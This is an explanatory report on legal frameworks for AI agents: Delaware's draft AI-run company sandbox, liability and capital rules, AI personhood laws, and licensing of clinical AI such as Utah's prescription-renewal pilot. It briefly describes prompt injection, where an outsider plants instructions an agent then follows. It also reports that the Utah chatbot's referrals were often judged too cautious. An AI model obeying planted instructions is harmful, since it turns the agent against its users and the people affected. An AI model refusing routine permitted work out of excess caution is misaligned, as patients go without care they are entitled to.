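A register of AI agents can accept a company as the responsible person, but that is reassuring only if people run the company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law may not require people to run it. His argument relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, which is popular with small businesses because its owners, called members, can arrange its management almost however they like. They do this in a private contract, the operating agreement.

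### A company with no members

In Bayern's scheme, a person forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides, and then leaves. The LLC is a legal person, so the software that controls it can in practice use its legal powers without becoming a legal person itself.

John Nay, who founded the AI compliance company Norm Ai, and the law professor Daniel Gervais addressed this question in *Science* in 2023. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) summarises their article as claiming that several states have no clear legal bar to a company run by an AI agent alone. This claim is cautious, because a law that does not clearly forbid something may not permit it either.

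The difficulty arises when an LLC's only member leaves. Under the model statute that many states follow, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, and Delaware has a similar rule. Bayern argues that the founder can override the 90-day rule in the operating agreement, because it is not on the model statute's list of rules that an agreement may not change. He also suggested that two LLCs could own each other, so that each would have the other as its member and no human member would remain.

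The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected this reading in a 2019 article for the *Nevada Law Journal*. Legislators who wrote a 90-day limit presumably expected companies to have members, and a judge would need a strong reason to let an ownerless one continue. Enforcement is also a problem, because if the software malfunctions and sends the company's money to a stranger, no member is left to sue for its return.

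Even if Bayern is right about the statutes, the company he describes would struggle to do business. An application for a federal tax number has to name a responsible individual, and a bank will ask who controls the account. The company might manage without a bank if it used only cryptocurrency and its suppliers accepted it.

A legislature could instead make the AI system itself a legal person. Rhee (2024) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that the law could do this, as it once did for business firms, and that an AI system could then serve as a director, officer, partner or manager. Rhee is describing an AI with self-awareness, agency and its own intelligence, so the argument does not depend on what today's agents can do.

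### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware officials want to settle part of the question by statute. The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. Each AIC would have exactly one member, either a person or an ordinary Delaware company or similar entity. An AIC without a member would dissolve, and one AIC could not be the member of another, so AICs could not use either of Bayern's designs.

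*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the General Assembly. The local news site Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. Because the draft imposes a tax, three-fifths of the members in each chamber would have to vote for it.

Some press coverage has been less precise. Cawley (2026), published on 1 November, is headlined *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. The headline also says the business would need only a single human, but it does not name the state. The description fits Delaware's draft except for the words "set up", because the future member has to sign and file the founding certificate.

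AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited programme in which chosen participants test something under supervision and are exempt from named rules. An AIC would pass through these stages:

1. A Delaware company or other entity applies. It describes the proposed business, the risks to the public and to counterparties, and how it would shut the test down. It discloses past convictions, judgments and investigations, lists each rule from which it wants an exemption, and swears that it can switch the agent off.
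2. The Secretary of State consults the agencies responsible for those rules and makes a recommendation within ten business days. An agency can veto any exemption from a rule it enforces, which could include Delaware's bar on non-human clinicians.
3. A committee approves or refuses the application within 30 days of filing, though it can extend the deadline.
4. The applicant forms the AIC, becomes its member and puts in enough cash to meet the capital rules. The Secretary of State then issues a registration number.
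5. The AIC has 24 months from that date to complete its test.

The programme would last 30 months, so only tests that began in its first six months could run for the full 24 months. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

In Friedman's terms, this is licensing rather than registration, because the committee can refuse an application. Unusually, its members must decide whether the applicant understands the innovation and has an adequate plan to monitor it, end it and protect counterparties if it fails. The draft sets no exam for the agent, so a committee could approve a careful company with a poor agent, or reject a good agent because its owner had written a bad plan.

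The committee would have ten voting members. The Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission would hold four of the seats. The governor would appoint four more members and the Secretary of State two, and they could remove these appointees at any time. Six votes are enough to act, so the six appointees could admit a company over the objections of the Attorney General and the Chief Justice.

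### What a counterparty learns

Before an AIC deals with a counterparty, it must disclose its member's name and contact details, its registration number, the liability shield and the date the test ends. It must also state that Delaware does not endorse the business and explain how to complain. A counterparty that goes ahead after receiving this notice accepts that only Delaware's Court of Chancery, a business court that sits without a jury, can hear disputes about the transaction.

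That makes the AIC much easier to sue than the anonymous furniture seller. Its founding certificate is public and names the member. It also needs a registered agent that has a staffed office in Delaware and already represents more than 50 ordinary entities. But the certificate would not identify the AI model in charge. A summary of the AI agent's structure, abilities and training goes into the operating agreement, which the company does not have to file. The member can change the AI agent without amending that agreement as long as the summary remains correct.

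Read literally, the draft would prevent an AIC from selling to individual shoppers. It allows an AIC to test its business only with a "counterparty", defines a counterparty as an entity, and excludes individuals from the meaning of "entity". An AIC could sell tables to a restaurant company but not to a family. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices, according to Quinn. A shop like that could not join Delaware's programme unless it sold only to companies. The restriction may be a drafting mistake, since the same chapter keeps consumer protection law in force, but it would be a sensible limit for a first test.

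Counterparties would also have to read the public certificate carefully. An AIC has power to act only within its statement of purpose, and outsiders are deemed to know the statement's contents. Suppose an AIC registered to sell furniture agrees to refit a restaurant's kitchen and then abandons the job. It could argue that it never had power to make the contract and that the restaurant should have known. Company law largely abandoned this kind of defence during the twentieth century because it harmed honest counterparties. The draft does not void such a contract outright, and the restaurant might be able to sue the member for allowing business outside the stated purpose.

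### Suspension without appeal

The Secretary of State could immediately suspend an AIC's member from the programme and order the company dissolved. Reasonable grounds to believe that the member was about to break the law would be enough, as would conduct "harmful to the interests of this State". The member could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. Decisions to admit or refuse an applicant could not be appealed.

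The draft achieves this by exempting the committee's decisions from the state's Administrative Procedures Act, the law under which people normally ask a court to review an agency's decisions. The need to act quickly when an agent may be doing damage is a good reason to allow suspension before objections are heard, but it does not explain why a judge should never hear them. A constitutional claim might still reach a court, but the Chief Justice or a designee would already have sat on the committee that made the decision.

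A slower option would be to ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the AIC. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could do this if the AIC was short of capital, had acted outside its purpose, was acting unlawfully or had gone 30 days without an AI agent. Once dissolved, the company would have to collect its assets and pay its debts before the member received anything.

Outsiders would find it hard to judge how well the officials were doing. Applications, reports and other records that companies submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but interim reports would be optional. Participants would have to keep their own records for at least two years after leaving the programme. Some claimants would have three years from a published notice of dissolution to sue, so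 a participant could lawfully delete the agent's logs before that time ran out.

### What the agent knows and intends

Many legal rules depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, usually requires a seller to know that a statement is false or to be reckless about its truth. Ohm identified the same problem in hacking law in his Senate testimony. The draft creates two presumptions to avoid any inquiry into what software thinks.

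The first concerns knowledge. An AI agent and its AIC are presumed to know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. If a safety notice about a chair was in the training data, the AIC could be presumed to know that the chair was dangerous, even if the agent never recalled the notice. The law attributes far less knowledge to human managers, because it does not presume that they remember everything they have read.

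Under the presumption of intent, the agent is taken to have meant whatever it did or told someone else to do, and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. So if an agent invents a delivery date to win an order, the company cannot defend itself by saying that language models make things up.

These rules would help claimants considerably, but they have drawbacks. A more capable model can derive more facts, so the AIC that uses it is presumed to know more, and a member could reduce that exposure by choosing a weaker model. The draft does not specify what evidence would rebut either presumption. The presumptions also do not apply to the member, so a court could treat the company as having intended a fraud even if the member did not. A federal prosecutor could not rely on them either, because a state cannot change the intent required for a federal crime.

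### When the member loses limited liability

Membership alone does not make an AIC's member liable for its debts. Courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts when the company was only their instrument, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The draft bars arguments that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent, as long as the AIC was adequately capitalised when it acted.

To have adequate capital, the AIC must be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time, and must have enough capital for the kind of business it does. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State would set. It must also hold at least that minimum in cash or short-term securities. Ordinary Delaware companies have no such minimum.

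Even if the AIC has enough capital, the member is liable for using it to commit fraud or a wilful violation of law. "Wilful" is defined broadly and covers a person who should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. The member is also liable for causing or allowing business that it knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's purpose. The member's own conduct is also subject to other laws, so a member who carelessly gave the agent access to dangerous machinery might be sued for doing so.

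Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who is Delaware's Secretary of State, write that the liability shield protects only participants that follow the rules. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, by the Innovation Attorney, also treats the activity log and the notice to counterparties as conditions of the shield. But nothing in the bill's liability section removes the shield solely because a member let the AIC skip its disclosures, though the member could lose its place in the programme.

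### Who bears a $1 million loss?

Suppose a furniture company forms an AIC to supply hotels. The AIC has $250,000 in cash and no debts, and the Secretary of State has set the minimum capital at $100,000. Its agent sells a hotel some chairs that fail fire regulations. The hotel loses $1 million because it has to close while it replaces them, and a court holds the AIC liable for the full amount. These figures are invented and exclude legal costs.

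The AIC pays its $250,000. If the shield works as it does for an ordinary LLC, the hotel bears the other $750,000.

Another part of the draft suggests that the hotel could recover its whole loss. The member must add capital whenever the AIC needs it to remain adequately capitalised, and a creditor can enforce this duty. After the judgment, the AIC needs assets of more than $1.1 million to cover the $1 million debt and the $100,000 minimum. It has $250,000, so the member would owe it more than $850,000, and the hotel could enforce payment.

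The two answers conflict because the liability section protects the member from paying the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", while the capital section seems to require such a contribution. A court might decide that the duty to add capital covers ordinary trading losses but not a disaster. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the member as shielded except where it fails to capitalise the company, which could support either reading. Legislators should settle this before anything else in the bill, because it determines who bears three-quarters of the hotel's loss.

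The duty also protects the hotel only up to the value of the member's assets. Only an entity can enter the programme, so the furniture company could set up a subsidiary to be the member. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised, but the draft defines that term only for AICs. If the subsidiary had $50,000, the hotel would recover only that much of the missing $750,000. The AIC must also reimburse its member for most membership liabilities and costs, so some of the $250,000 might go to the member's lawyers.

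If the law made the user of an AI agent strictly liable, the furniture company would owe the $750,000 whether or not it had been careless. If it had only $300,000, the hotel would still lose $450,000. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* questions whether users, including individuals and small firms with little technical skill, should carry all such risks. One example is a prompt injection attack, in which an outsider plants instructions that the agent then follows. A small shop could not have foreseen the attack, though the person harmed had no way to prevent it either.

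If insurance with cover of $1 million were compulsory, the AIC would pay the first $250,000 of the loss and an insurer would then pay the remaining $750,000. If one AIC in 200 caused such a loss each year, the insurer would pay out an average of $3,750 a year per company and charge somewhat more to cover its costs. Delaware's draft lets an AIC buy insurance but doesn't require it.

| Rule | Who bears the remaining $750,000 | What could leave the hotel short |
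|---|---|---|
| AIC, if the shield prevails | The hotel | Nothing further, since it already bears the loss |
| AIC, if the duty to add capital prevails | The member | A member with few assets |
| Strict liability of the user | The user | A user who cannot pay |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | A low limit or an exclusion in the policy |

The rule also affects how careful the owner is. With the same one-in-200 risk, the expected harm is $5,000 a year, but a shielded member can lose only the AIC's $250,000, an average of $1,250 a year. A $3,000 safety check that removed the risk would be worth buying for society as a whole, but not for the member. Strict liability would make a solvent user buy it. Insurance would too if the insurer could see the check and cut the premium, but insurers have little experience of losses from AI agents and may price them crudely at first.

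Delaware's presumption of intent might give insurers a reason to refuse to pay. Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured intended, and an insurer could argue that the law presumes the agent intended to sell the chairs and to cause the foreseeable result. A statute that made insurance compulsory would have to rule out this argument.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues would use a company called the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to deter AI agents. Like an AIC, it would be a legal person owned by a human and run by AI agents.

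The A-corp would hold the money, computing power and accounts that its agents need. If agents with conflicting goals share control, one may waste or seize the money, so Arbel and colleagues expect agents to admit only others that want the same things. Each A-corp would then roughly correspond to a group of agents with a common goal, which is how it is meant to supply thick identity.

| | AIC | A-corp |
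|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | One member, which must be an entity during the test | Human owners |
| Who decides | One AI agent that the member chooses and can replace | The AI agents that control the company |
| Whose assets pay | The AIC's, and possibly the member's through the duty to add capital | The A-corp's, with the owner's share depending on the liability rule |
| Is registration compulsory? | No, operators apply if they want the benefits | Yes, for agents that take economically significant actions |

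An AIC is poorly suited to deterring the agent itself. Its member can replace the agent at any time and withdraw profits above the required capital, so the agent has no secure control over the company's property. Only the member may bring a lawsuit in the AIC's name, although John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who principally drafted the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits. The operating agreement binds the agent, but only the AIC and the member can enforce it.

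That arrangement keeps people in control and is probably safer for ordinary commerce. The A-corp relies on a prediction that agents will sort themselves by their goals, but there is only weak evidence that today's agents have stable goals. If the prediction is wrong, an A-corp would leave a company with managers who are harder to dismiss.

A more practical difference is whether registration is compulsory. An AIC's member chooses to accept capital rules, disclosures and supervision. The anonymous operator in the earlier examples would never apply, so Delaware could learn a good deal about cooperative companies but very little about the others.

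### Would the shield work, and who needs it?

The corporate lawyer John Jenkins, who found the idea hard to take seriously, asked in *Alternative Entities* (2026) why anyone would want a legal form that protects the owners of Skynet, the AI system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He also reported that Ann Lipton, a law professor, doubts whether an AIC would give its owners the protection they expect. Andrew Baker of UC Berkeley, by contrast, told the *Financial Times* that the protection looked too generous and that nobody had justified it properly, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

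Zeberkiewicz answers that the AIC would protect its owner as any limited liability company does, and he describes this protection as the incentive to enter the programme. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add that criminal and consumer protection law would apply in full, that capital would back the agent's promises, and that officials could shut a company down. They argue that a recognised legal identity makes an agent traceable and gives claimants an entity to sue.

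A simpler reason to doubt the shield's value, which lends some support to Lipton, is that an ordinary LLC already provides limited liability. The furniture company could form one this afternoon, put $250,000 into it, appoint an employee as manager and let an AI agent make nearly every decision. It would not need a committee or a minimum amount of capital, and it would have no duty to add more. Werbach's tiers have the same problem. Compared with an LLC, the AIC offers a firmer defence against piercing the veil, legal recognition of the agent as manager, and exemptions from other rules. The exemptions may turn out to be the main attraction. When asked which rules companies would want to escape, Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee behind the proposal, told Spotlight Delaware that the committee would find out when they applied.

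Limited liability may also protect an AIC's owners less when the company is sued in another state. Courts usually let the law of the state where a company was formed decide whether its owners must pay its debts. The Innovation Attorney notes that scholars have begun to ask whether another state's court would do the same for an AIC when a local resident sues and no human made the decision. The hotel would have accepted Delaware's court by dealing with the AIC, but a rival that lost business because the agent published false safety warnings would not have agreed to that and could sue in its own state.

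### Competing for fees

Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees from companies that make it their legal home, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI Commission in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". In April the investor Mark Cuban had posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox project.

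The test would earn Delaware little, because each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000 and the state would need 20,000 of them to add 1% to its $2 billion. The financial interest lies in what comes afterwards, because officials hope to move the AIC from the sandbox into permanent law. Patibanda-Sanchez, who has already promoted the experiment in print with the head of Norm Ai, would chair the admissions committee, set the minimum capital and oversee the final report on whether the experiment worked. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework for companies that want to take part, and it sells compliance tools that an AIC might need. None of this shows bad faith, but an independent evaluator would make a favourable report much easier to believe.

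Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, warned in 2018 that competition between states would lead one of them to offer companies without human control, whatever the others thought. Scholars have argued since the 1970s over whether such competition makes company law worse or better. Defenders of competition say investors pay less for shares in a company governed by bad law, which gives states a reason to write good law. That defence does not apply here, because the hotel's neighbours and the furniture seller's rivals do not buy shares in the AIC, and the AIC's owner gains from a rule that leaves them with the loss.

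Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez draw the opposite conclusion from competition. They argue that if the United States does not offer autonomous businesses a supervised legal form, those businesses will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. This is plausible for some firms. But a public certificate and a capital requirement will not bring back an operator who wants anonymity, and a firm that wants to obey the law can already use an LLC. Delaware's committee could also agree with other states and foreign regulators to admit each other's companies, which might spread good standards or let the least demanding member set them.

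On 26 October James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Meyer for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement in the plan. In a press release reprinted by Targeted News Service, he complained of a "lack of transparency". TechSpot reported that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on what states do with AI, and that the governor's office was reviewing Comer's letter.

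### Laws that deny AI legal personality

Other states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personality to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies and courts from recognising AI as a person in 2024. An Ohio bill from 2025 would go further by preventing an AI system from owning property or serving as a director, officer or manager of a company, and would leave its owners and users responsible for harm.

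In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" in law, so that they could make good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the proposal, and by 2020 the Parliament had decided that AI did not need legal personality.

The main objection is that people would use artificial persons to escape their own liability, leaving victims to sue something with no money and no fear of punishment. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this argument in 2017, and it does not depend on whether machines can think. Companies already create this danger, but they have human managers whom a court can fine or imprison. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, two of the A-corp's designers, argue instead that a few basic rights might make an AI system safer, because a system that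 can own property and enforce contracts has something to lose from conflict with people.

Much of this dispute depends on who the legal person is, which the label "AI personhood" obscures. In an AIC, the company is the legal person, and the agent owns nothing and cannot sue. Idaho's law would therefore not obviously stop Idaho from creating one. Ohio's bill would prevent this in Ohio, because it bars AI agents from serving as managers. Delaware's drafters blurred the distinction between the agent and a legal person in one place, by defining "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to the manager. They probably did this only to make the sentences about managers work, but a court in Utah might have to decide whether accepting an AIC's manager amounts to recognising an AI as a person.

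## Could an AI system be licensed to practise medicine?

A medical licence is meant to show that a doctor is good at the work, which neither a register entry nor a company of its own shows about an AI agent. American states now disagree about whether software can have anything similar to a medical licence. Utah has let an AI system handle prescription renewals since January 2026, and in April Delaware barred non-human entities from holding a doctor's or nurse's licence.

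### What a medical licence contains

To get a full licence from a state, an American physician must complete four years of medical school, pass a three-part national examination and train under supervision in a hospital, usually for one to three years. The licence covers every branch of medicine, so hospitals separately decide which procedures each doctor may perform there. Most states also require continuing education. A state medical board investigates complaints and can suspend or revoke the licence, and most doctors carry malpractice insurance, which pays patients injured by careless treatment.

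The law allows nurse practitioners and physician assistants a narrower range of work, or scope of practice, than physicians. In many states they must also work with a physician, at least at first. Utah required physician assistants to do so for 10,000 hours before practising independently, and in 2026 it cut the requirement to 8,500 hours, according to COPIC's *Legislative Landscape* (2026).

Regulators have usually treated medical software as a product rather than a practitioner. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats patients. The manufacturer states the software's purpose, such as finding high-risk lesions in lung scans, and submits evidence about that use. Licensing, by contrast, relies on a person's judgement in cases that no examiner foresaw.

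The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks, as Bressman, Shachar and Stern note in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. A chatbot that can discuss a rash, an insulin dose and a bereavement in one conversation has no single intended use. It may also have no single manufacturer, because one company can train the model, another fine-tune it and a third supply plug-ins, according to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*

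### Which parts would work for software?

Bressman and colleagues propose licensing such systems much as states license clinicians, ideally through a new federal board. The middle column of this table summarises their proposal.

| Part of the licence | Proposed equivalent for AI | What changes with software |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | A test for each skill | Retesting is cheap, but the model may have seen the questions in training |
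| Supervised practice | A "residency" in selected health systems | Many sessions can run at once, but they share the same weaknesses |
| Scope of practice | A list of approved tasks, patients and degrees of autonomy | Software can block work outside the list |
| Continuing education | A yearly retest and reports on performance | The model may change many times between tests |
| Discipline | Probation, required fixes, suspension or revocation | Suspension affects every patient at once |
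| Liability | The supervising clinician and hospital for riskier work, the developer for more autonomous work | One fault can produce many claims |

Of the requirements for a medical licence, the examination is the easiest to apply to an AI system and continuing education is the hardest. A yearly retest would not be frequent enough, because a developer can replace the model overnight.

Supervised practice is hard to speed up, even though an AI system running 8,500 sessions at once could complete a Utah physician assistant's supervised hours in one hour. Supervisors also learn from what happens to patients afterwards, and it may take months to find out whether a treatment worked.

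### Does licensing protect patients or doctors?

Kenneth Arrow gave the classic economic explanation for medical licensing in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). Patients often don't know what treatment they need, and even afterwards they may not know whether the doctor helped, because many illnesses pass on their own. They have to trust the doctor, and a minimum standard for entering the profession gives them a reason to do so. Arrow accepted that the standard also restricts supply and raises prices.

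Friedman thought doctors had used licensing to keep their numbers down. He pointed out that the United States admitted no more foreign-trained physicians to practice in the five years after 1933 than in the five years before, although many were trying to leave Germany. He also argued that licensing could lower the quality of care, because people who cannot get a doctor turn to unregulated substitutes.

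Later research supports much of Friedman's complaint about cost. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) found that about 29% of American workers needed a licence, and that licensed workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without one. This higher pay does not necessarily reflect better work. In an earlier study of dentists, Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) found that states with stricter licensing had higher prices, but that Air Force recruits from those states had no healthier teeth than other recruits.

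Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023) studied occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing reduced the total benefit to workers and customers by about 12%. That result provides little evidence about physicians, because every state licenses them.

The best evidence for licensing comes from a study of American midwifery laws from 1900 to 1940. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that requiring midwives to have a licence cut deaths among mothers by 6% to 7%. Many midwives at the time had no formal training, so even a modest standard could make a difference.

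Nurse practitioners offer the closest comparison with clinical AI, because states have had to decide how much of a physician's work they may do. Kleiner and three co-authors (2016) found that restricting their power to prescribe raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3% to 16%, with no detectable effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. In emergency care, by contrast, David Chan and Yiqun Chen (2022) found that patients in veterans' hospitals stayed 11% longer in the emergency department when a nurse practitioner treated them instead of a physician, and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions in the next month. Even so, a randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperformed a randomly chosen physician in 38% of pairs.

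These findings suggest that a state should be more willing to allow AI into routine work, where restrictions have raised prices without improving care, than into difficult work. Renewing a stable patient's blood pressure tablets is closer to a child check-up, while diagnosing a new patient's chest pain is closer to emergency care.

Licensing boards can protect their own members from competition. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop selling teeth whitening after dentists complained about these competitors' low prices. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that such a board could be sued under competition law unless the state actively supervised it. But practitioners are also the people most likely to recognise bad treatment, so a board without them would be more likely to miss it. A rule that benefits practitioners may also protect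 patients, so it should be judged more on the evidence for it than on who asked for it.

### Proposals to license clinical AI

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let an AI system count as a prescriber under federal law if a state had authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. The system could then prescribe without a human signing each prescription. The bill leaves states to decide what authorisation involves.

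In another *JAMA* article, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter also endorsed licensing, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*. They thought it especially important for systems that set their own goals and carry out tasks without supervision. An editorial in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, called the idea a "clever thought experiment" and said it would be difficult to decide who is responsible and to find regulators with enough expertise.

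The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766*, from March 2026, would license the company that operates the AI system. The licence would state how independently the system may work. At the highest level of independence, the system could diagnose patients and prescribe anything except controlled drugs without a person reviewing each case.

Applicants would need malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and a physician as medical director. Anyone who owned 10% or more of the company would have to give fingerprints for a criminal record check. Fully autonomous systems would also have to match or beat a reasonably prudent human clinician on tests that the board sets. The first licence would be provisional and last up to two years.

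Four details of the bill deserve attention:

- **Insurance.** The company's cover must match what a human specialist needs. A typical American policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. If a faulty update injured 200 patients and each was owed $100,000, the bill would be $20 million, but such a policy and the minimum bond would pay only $3.05 million.
- **Records.** The company must save every version of its system, but only for two years after that version's first use. Iowa generally gives patients two years to sue from when they discover an injury, so the saved version could be gone before a claim begins.
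- **Deadlines.** The board normally has 90 days to decide on a complete application. If it is late, the company gets a temporary licence by swearing that it meets the requirements. A medical graduate does not become a doctor because the examiners are behind with their marking.
- **Votes.** Any rule that significantly restricts AI providers needs two-thirds of the board, which is eight votes out of 11. Four seats go to experts in fields such as AI, health technology and patient safety, and those four could block a restriction that the other seven members all supported.

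The last provision shows that newcomers can capture a licensing system too. The bill follows a model from the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank. The institute's lobbyist was the only speaker in favour of the bill at a hearing that Iowa Public Radio (2026) covered. The institute's summary, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), defends the two-thirds rule as protection against "professional turf wars". It also argues that people will use medical AI whatever legislators do, so states should bring it inside the regulated system. This argument resembles Friedman's point about unregulated substitutes, but it does not explain why safety rules need a larger majority than decisions to admit a company.

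A lobbyist for independent physicians told the same hearing that a trained human should remain as a safety check. The free-market Idaho Freedom Foundation marked down a similar bill in Idaho for creating a new board and licensing programme. Both bills went to committee in March, and BillTrack50's pages for *IA HSB766* (2026) and *ID H0945* (2026) show no further progress.

### Utah's prescription pilot

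In January 2026, although no licence for AI systems existed, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy began a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as it keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state negotiated this waiver for one company, and no general standard lets a competitor qualify. But Bressman thinks the waiver has much the same effect as a licence, and told the Associated Press that "we have crossed a threshold" (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

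A patient confirms their identity on a website and answers questions about their health. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug. The pilot originally covered 192 drugs for chronic conditions and has since dropped one.

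Human review is meant to decrease in three phases. In the first, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. In the second, the company checks 10% of cases, and in the third it checks a random sample. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in the first phase after seven months. Its published results therefore describe an AI system working under supervision.

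Over the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest, which then went to a second physician. Between them, the two physicians approved 97% of the recommendations. The chatbot referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31% of these referrals were too cautious.

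At those rates, the chatbot would recommend renewal for 720 of 1,000 requests. The first physician would accept about 655 of those recommendations and the second about 43 more, leaving about 22 that neither would accept. The chatbot would refer 280 patients, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

The 97% figure is biased in the chatbot's favour because a second physician reviewed only the disputed cases, and might have objected to a few of the 655 accepted renewals. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. Utah officials told the medical licensing board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, according to the state's *Healthcare AI* slides. That is a fairer benchmark than perfect agreement, but agreement among doctors does not show that their decisions were correct.

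In a second pilot, Legion Health uses AI to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs under stricter numerical targets. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's early results would miss both targets, though the two companies may measure agreement differently.

Even these targets cannot rule out rare, serious mistakes. Suppose an AI system approves one dangerous renewal in every 2,000. The chance of seeing no such mistake would be 88% in the first 250 cases and 54% in all 1,250. If the system then handled a million renewals a year, it would make about 500 dangerous mistakes. Doctors with the same error rate would make just as many, but their mistakes would vary, whereas the software's might all come from one missing drug interaction. The developer could correct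 that fault everywhere at once if someone was still checking enough cases to notice it.

Utah's evidence on safety is reassuring but limited. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had planned to measure most of them in later phases.

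Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. However, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, said that courts had not settled who is liable, mostly because nobody had asked them to, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Mello considers most of the drugs low-risk but worries that approving one use of AI quickly leads to others. By October the Utah programme had four companies, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, and officials had asked the licensing board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

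Those officials did not consult the board before the first pilot. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards. Its 11 doctors asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported their request. The state kept the pilot running but promised to involve the board more, and the state and the board have since formed a working group.

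The board had good grounds to object, whatever its motives. In April the state was relying largely on the company's own data, and none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the pilot was a doctor. The board's absence also left the pilot without the people who normally decide when a trainee is ready to work alone. Its objection could still look like the North Carolina dentists' complaint, because doctors may lose business to a prescribing chatbot.

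It is also uncertain how federal law applies. Doctronic regards its service as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but some experts think it is a device that needs FDA clearance. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### States that reserve clinical licences for humans

Delaware's law took effect on 23 April 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it bars any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from holding a licence as a physician, physician assistant or any of three kinds of nurse, and from using those titles. The law does not stop a doctor from using AI. It names only existing professions, so a later legislature could create a separate licence for AI companies, as the Iowa bill would. The AIC programme could also waive the ban.

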